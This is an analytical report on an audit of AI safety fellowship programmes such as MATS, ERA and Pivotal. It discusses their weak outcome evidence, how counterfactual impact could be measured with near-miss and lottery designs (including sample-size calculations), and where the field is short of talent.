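None of the 17 programmes had published a comparison between its participants and any other group. Two gave the response rate for the survey behind their claims, and one gave a full cost per outcome. None had decided before a cohort began how it would measure success. Yet most of them score applicants, reject a large majority and keep their contact details, so they already have much of what they need to compare participants with rejected applicants.

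The auditor also thought that the best-funded programmes tended to disclose the least. AI Safety Camp, which runs on $60,000 to $300,000 a year, was the only one to have commissioned an outside assessment and published it in full. Sam Holton and Misha Yagudin, who wrote the assessment for the consultancy Arb Research, disclosed that Arb's directors were alumni of the camp, so it was not completely independent.

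Ryan Kidd, who runs MATS, suggested more simply that the camp had more reason to pay for an assessment because it had struggled to raise money. He also pointed out that MATS is the richest of the programmes and shares a lot of data. Both points are fair, and 17 programmes are too few to establish a general link between money and secrecy. Neither point affects the main finding that nobody had published a comparison.

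The audit quickly led ML4Good, which runs AI safety bootcamps, to publish an assessment it had previously used only in a funding application. The assessment gives a response rate and a full cost per outcome, but it has no comparison group either.

### Would the fellow have got there anyway?

The share of alumni in safety jobs is a poor measure of a programme's counterfactual impact. The auditor proposed testing whether the fellow would have reached the job anyway and whether the employer would have filled the post equally well with someone else.

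Catherine Brewer's career shows how hard it is to answer even the first part. Brewer attended the Cambridge fellowship in 2022 and later joined Coefficient Giving, so ERA includes Brewer among its successes. Asya Bergal's *The case for AI safety capacity-building work* (2026) reports that Brewer found the careers organisation 80,000 Hours before university, joined Oxford's effective altruism group, and applied to the Cambridge fellowship because someone in the group suggested it. Brewer then did a GovAI fellowship and found it even more helpful. All four organisations could count Brewer as a success, but they can't all take full credit.

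Programmes usually try to measure this effect by asking alumni what would have happened otherwise. In a MATS survey, 78% of respondents said that one of their publications "possibly" or "probably" would not have happened without the programme. However, "possibly" could describe almost any paper, and only 46% of alumni replied. The survey also found that 30% would have taken part without a stipend. The auditor considered this a warning sign, because people that keen are the most likely to have entered the field without help. It may be weaker evidence than the auditor thought, since someone willing to work unpaid could still need a mentor and a reference.

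Coefficient Giving has also relied on a 2023 survey in which its staff asked 329 people who worked on catastrophic risks, or seemed likely to, for the four most important influences on their careers. Bergal, who works on the team that funds such programmes, reports that 60% named something her team was funding. University groups were named most often, by 25%, and six people named MATS. She acknowledges that the team found respondents partly through organisations it funded, and that being surveyed by a funder may have made them think of its grantees.

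The larger problem is that nearly everyone surveyed was already in the field or close to it. The questionnaire probably didn't reach people who completed a fellowship and then went into banking, or people whom a fellowship rejected. The survey is decent evidence that many successful careers included one of these programmes, but it can't show how many of those careers depended on them.

The cost of adding one person to the field depends on how much a programme raises each fellow's chance of a career there. Pivotal's grant for 2024 came to about $26,400 per fellow. If the fellowship raised that chance by 40 percentage points, the funder paid about $66,000 for each additional person. If it raised the chance by 10 points, the funder paid $264,000. The list of alumni and their employers could be the same in both cases.

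A fellowship can also help people who would have entered the field anyway. Julian Hazell of Coefficient Giving told Bergal that he would probably have ended up in AI governance regardless, but that a career grant and the GovAI fellowship made him useful much sooner. If advanced AI is only a few years away, starting a year earlier could matter a lot. But it is still a much smaller benefit than gaining a whole career's work, and a placement rate doesn't distinguish between the two.

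### Would someone else have filled the post as well?

Suppose UK AISI hires a former LASR Labs fellow who would otherwise be writing trading software. If the runner-up was just as good, UK AISI has gained very little. The field could still gain if the runner-up takes another safety job that would otherwise have stayed empty. An evaluator might therefore have to follow several people and vacancies to work out the effect of one placement.

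80,000 Hours' *AI safety fieldbuilding* gives a reason to think placements often matter. Some jobs attract hundreds of applicants, but only a few have what the employer wants, and those few tend to receive several offers. The best candidate is often much better than the second-best, and an employer may fail to hire anyone, particularly for a senior post. If this is right, a good fellowship can improve the work even when the number of jobs stays the same.

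However, 80,000 Hours would like more people to run training programmes, and it gives no figures on how large the gap usually is. The auditor also found that 80,000 Hours was the only organisation whose own evidence came close to meeting the second part of the test. It had recorded 15 hires through its headhunting service in which the employer was not otherwise considering the candidate. This evidence is useful, but it doesn't show how good the next candidate was.

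Founders are an exception, because they create posts instead of competing for them. Marius Hobbhahn started Apollo Research after a MATS fellowship in 2023, and he credits MATS with its existence. Pivotal's alumni have founded at least three organisations. One successful founder could matter more than a cohort of ordinary placements, and a simple employment rate would not reflect this.

Readers of the audit pointed out that a fellowship may also save employers time. In interviews by MATS, employers said they trusted a reference from a known safety researcher more than credentials, interviews or even publications. They have too few senior staff to risk a bad hire. A three-month fellowship lets a mentor watch someone work, and the mentor's opinion helps an employer even if the fellow learned nothing. Some employers found three months too short to distinguish an independent researcher from one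 who works well only under close supervision. Extensions of six months should help with that.

### Comparing fellows with people who just missed out

The auditor proposes a regression discontinuity study, a method economists have used to study early-career research grants and a start-up accelerator. It requires a programme to score applicants and admit everyone at or above a cutoff. If the cutoff is 7.0, an applicant with 7.1 is probably only slightly better than one with 6.9, but only the first gets a place. The evaluator plots later careers against scores and looks for a sudden jump at 7.0. If about 50% of the people just below the cutoff work in AI safety 18 months later, and 65% of those just above it do, the programme probably accounts for most of the 15-point difference.

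The study would need no new cohort, and it might not need a survey because many people's jobs and publications are public. A programme would need applicants' consent or another legal basis to reuse their scores, and it would have to hide their identities in the analysis.

The method works best when scores near the cutoff depend mostly on luck, and some evidence suggests they do. The auditor cites a senior researcher who compared early and later impressions of 60 junior safety researchers. On a ten-point scale, ratings hardly changed on average, but individual changes had a standard deviation of 1.37 points. One of the two who eventually did best had seemed below average at first. If experienced people misjudge newcomers by that much, the order of the 25th and 26th applicants can't mean much.

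#### How many people would it take?

A simpler study would compare all the fellows with an equal number of near-miss applicants, the people who scored just below the line. If *p* is the share of fellows who end up in safety work and *q* is the share of near-misses, the number needed in each group is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p(1 − p) + q(1 − q)] ÷ (p − q)²

The 1.96 limits the risk of a false alarm to 5%, and the 0.84 gives the study an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. The terms in square brackets measure how much the results would vary by chance. For shares of 70% and 50%, this gives

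n = 7.84 × (0.21 + 0.25) ÷ 0.04 = about 91

A programme with 25 fellows per cohort would therefore need four cohorts. A study of one cohort and 25 near-misses would have roughly a three-in-ten chance of detecting the difference. A reader of the audit worried that if such a study found no difference, people would conclude that the programme didn't work, when the study had been too small to tell.

Small differences require far more people, because the gap between the two shares is squared.

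| Fellows in safety work | Near-misses in safety work | People per group | Cohorts of 25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 50% | 91 | 4 |
| 70% | 56% | 183 | 8 |
| 70% | 60% | 353 | 15 |

The middle row allows for the likelihood that many people who narrowly miss one fellowship will get into another. Suppose that 50% of near-misses would enter the field without any fellowship, but 30% of them attend a similar programme that raises their chances by 20 percentage points. The near-miss group's share rises to 56%, and the study needs twice as many people. It would also measure the value of ERA compared with what applicants do instead, including MATS or Pivotal. That may well be the right comparison for a funder deciding whether Europe needs another programme.

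This simple comparison favours the programme, because the fellows include its very best applicants and the near-misses do not. A true discontinuity study corrects for that by estimating how outcomes rise with the score, but it needs more people to do so. Everyone above the line has both a higher score and a place, so it is hard to separate the effects of the two. If scores are spread evenly on both sides of the line and the evaluator fits one straight trend, the correlation between having a place and having a high score is about 0.87. Its square is 0.75, and the sample has to grow by a factor of

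1 ÷ (1 − 0.75) = 4

The number of people needed per group rises from 91 to about 364, or 15 cohorts. An evaluator who relied only on scores very close to the cutoff would need even more. The auditor therefore recommends combining data from several programmes, which would give a better answer about fellowships in general but a poorer one about any single one.

ERA has enough alumni for the simple comparison, but many early fellows worked on nuclear weapons or climate change, so a job in AI safety would be a poor measure of their success. A strict discontinuity study would also be difficult, because ERA's 2023 round had a separate and rather flexible admission cutoff for each subject, and at Pivotal each mentor in effect sets their own. Either programme could still follow up applicants who narrowly missed a place.

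#### The best fellows

A near-miss study, which compares the last applicants admitted with the first ones rejected, can't show what a fellowship does for its strongest participants. An organiser at ML4Good said that its bootcamps exist mainly for the best three people in a group of 15, who often have more impact than the other 12 combined. Comparing the 15th applicant with the 16th would reveal little about the bootcamp's effect on those three.

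The auditor replied that outstanding applicants are the most likely to enter the field without help, so the programme may make more difference to someone near the admissions cutoff. This is plausible for people who simply want a job. It is less clear for a future founder, who might have got a good job without the fellowship but never met the right colleagues. The auditor accepts that a near-miss study is better for deciding whether to fund ten more places than whether a programme should exist.

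### Speed, private evaluations and lotteries

Kidd's main defence of MATS was that it exists to get talented people into AI safety careers as fast as possible. He expects artificial general intelligence within a few years and thinks every cohort matters. The most important results, such as new organisations, usually take 6 to 18 months to appear, so it takes a long time to judge whether a cohort has succeeded.

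Those are good reasons not to pause a programme while somebody measures it, but much weaker reasons to leave old application data unused, since following up people who applied in 2024 would not delay anybody. Evaluators can also measure speed. If fellows find their first safety job eight months sooner than applicants who narrowly missed a place, the programme has accelerated their careers, even if both groups have the same employment rate after three years.

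Kidd also said that Coefficient Giving has carried out several detailed, unpublished evaluations of MATS. He suspects that it does the same for other large grantees, and that its staff might evaluate them better than an outsider would. Judging whether a research agenda reduces existential risk requires a lot of technical knowledge, and experts disagree even about whether some well-known safety methods have helped. He would still welcome an independent evaluator with the right expertise, but thinks such people are hard to hire.

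The private evaluations may be excellent, but funders choose among grants, which is a different task from measuring what one programme caused. Applicants, other donors and the organisers of smaller programmes also can't learn from evaluations they can't read. An evaluator doesn't need deep knowledge of AI to find out where applicants are employed 18 months after applying.

Coefficient Giving's *Reflecting on our Recent Effective Careers RFP* (2026) reports a similar inconsistency in a neighbouring field. Its open call drew 474 applications from organisations that help people into high-impact careers of many kinds, and the applicants varied widely in how they tracked outcomes. Coefficient Giving was considering a project to set clearer standards. It has more power than any single programme to make tracking consistent, because it could require grantees to follow up the people they narrowly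 rejected.

One reader with experience in global health proposed a randomised trial. MATS could draw lots for places among its best applicants in one round, then follow both those admitted and those turned away for several years. Kidd objected that mentors are volunteers who choose their own fellows, and that the most sought-after ones want to work only with the best. A badly matched fellow would waste the time of a mentor, who is much harder to replace.

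However, a programme could admit its top 15 applicants as usual and fill the last ten places by lottery from the next 20, provided that it explained this before anyone applied. If ranks are mostly noise at that level, the average quality of the cohort should hardly fall. ERA could do this more easily than MATS or Pivotal, because it admits fellows before it looks for mentors. But with ten winners and ten losers per round, ERA would need ten rounds to reach even the 91 per group in the easiest example.

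The person who suggested randomising also worried that organisers could study past applicants privately and publish the results only if they liked them. The auditor proposed that programmes publish their definitions of success and their method before looking at the data, and that someone who didn't know which applicants had been fellows then classify the applicants' careers.

### Is the field short of junior researchers?

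Weronika Żurek's *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* (2026), a review of what people in the field have written about hiring, forecasts that 2,000 to 2,500 fellows will graduate from AI safety research programmes in 2026. The main rounds of ERA, Pivotal and LASR Labs contribute perhaps 150 of them, or 6–8%. 80,000 Hours estimates that just over a thousand people worked full-time on risks from advanced AI in 2025, so a single year's fellows may outnumber the field's recent workforce. Some people attend more than one programme, so the number of individuals is smaller.

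The estimate has less support than its frequent repetition suggests, because the published versions probably all come from one source. Kairos and Constellation, two organisations that train people for the field, published the same range in April 2026, a month before Żurek, and 80,000 Hours cites them for its own figure of about 2,000. Still, the estimate would have to be wrong by a large factor to change the general picture.

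#### Supervisors, managers and organisers

Żurek concludes that technical research is most short of senior people who can supervise others. Research managers are especially hard to find, though they need not be brilliant researchers. She also reports shortages of experienced heads of operations and of grant-makers, of whom there are only 30 to 60 in AI safety worldwide. She thinks further training programmes would still be useful if they aimed at more senior people or filled particular gaps.

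Żurek had been in AI safety for four months when she wrote the review, and she warns that much of her evidence comes from MATS and Coefficient Giving. She is least certain about governance, where she found almost no recent public information about what employers need. Unpublished data pointed to demand for experienced political operators and for people who understand both technology and policy. Mixed programmes such as ERA aim to produce the second group.

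The interviews by MATS show how a field can have too few researchers and still turn many away. A senior researcher can supervise only a few juniors well. Organisations therefore hire people who need very little supervision, and able beginners can't get the experience they need to be hired. AI is making this worse, because experienced engineers notice when an AI system has written bad code, while juniors often accept it. Employers expected to need fewer junior people for routine technical work within two to five years.

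Posts outside research seem even harder to fill. Kairos and Constellation say that a research vacancy often attracts dozens of qualified applicants, while other posts may attract five or fewer, despite hundreds of applications. By their count, programmes for non-researchers train only about 300 people a year. The vacancy figures are partly anecdotal, and the two organisations published them in the announcement of their own programme for generalists. They claim that generalists are currently harder to find than researchers, not that generalists are more valuable.

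In 2025, Clay had blamed the training programmes for this imbalance. He argued that almost all the paid routes into AI safety select for research ability, so people who would make excellent managers or campaigners either fail to get in or try to become researchers. Some of the successful researchers later move into management or policy, which may be only their second-best skill. A research fellowship also shows commitment, so a former fellow can be hired for a management job over an experienced manager.

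One reader who had done a lot of hiring disagreed with that last example. Between those two candidates, the reader would choose the former researcher, who could learn to manage people, over the manager, who could not easily learn enough about the technology to set good priorities. A former civil servant had found the same. Clay said the argument had changed his mind. If the reader and the civil servant are right, research fellowships supply some of the managers the field lacks, though several years later.

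#### The case for training more juniors

Some former fellows of the European programmes, such as Oscar Delaney, already work as mentors or research managers. A field that stopped training beginners in 2026 would have fewer supervisors in 2030. This argument for training beginners is stronger for people who expect advanced AI to take a decade than for those who, like Kidd, expect it within a few years.

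Bergal thinks training is worthwhile even on short timelines, because she has often seen people begin useful work within a year of getting involved. Commenting on her essay, one reader predicted that about half of those who start on AI safety in the next year will never catch up with AI systems as researchers. Another replied that very little of the field's impact comes through research, and that more comes from helping people understand the risks. That may be a good defence of training people in general, but it is harder to apply to a fellowship that requires every team to write a technical paper.

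80,000 Hours argues that the field needs more people of every kind because the AI industry is growing faster than AI safety. The best people also achieve far more than average, so a programme that finds one exceptional researcher in 50 could be a good investment. tilmanr, an organiser of Pivotal's first fellowship, thinks expanding MATS and similar programmes will not be enough, because some talented people don't want to move or don't see themselves as the kind of person these programmes want. New programmes could target historians, financial traders or people who investigate using public sources.

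A reader replied that there may not be enough paid jobs for the people such programmes train. Fellows who found no job would lose their new skills or leave the field, and the money spent on them would be largely wasted. Another commenter, on Bergal's essay, expected donors at Anthropic to provide much more funding soon, which would make good people and projects the scarce resource. But new funding can't immediately produce experienced supervisors, so it might help senior candidates long before it helped someone who had just finished a nine-week fellowship.

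Data from employers could settle much of this disagreement. The auditor suggests tracking how long vacancies stay open, how often organisations readvertise them and why searches fail. It would be even easier to ask every employer who hires a former fellow what they would have done if that person had not applied. LASR Labs, whose alumni mostly compete for technical research jobs, could ask a few dozen hiring managers in an afternoon.
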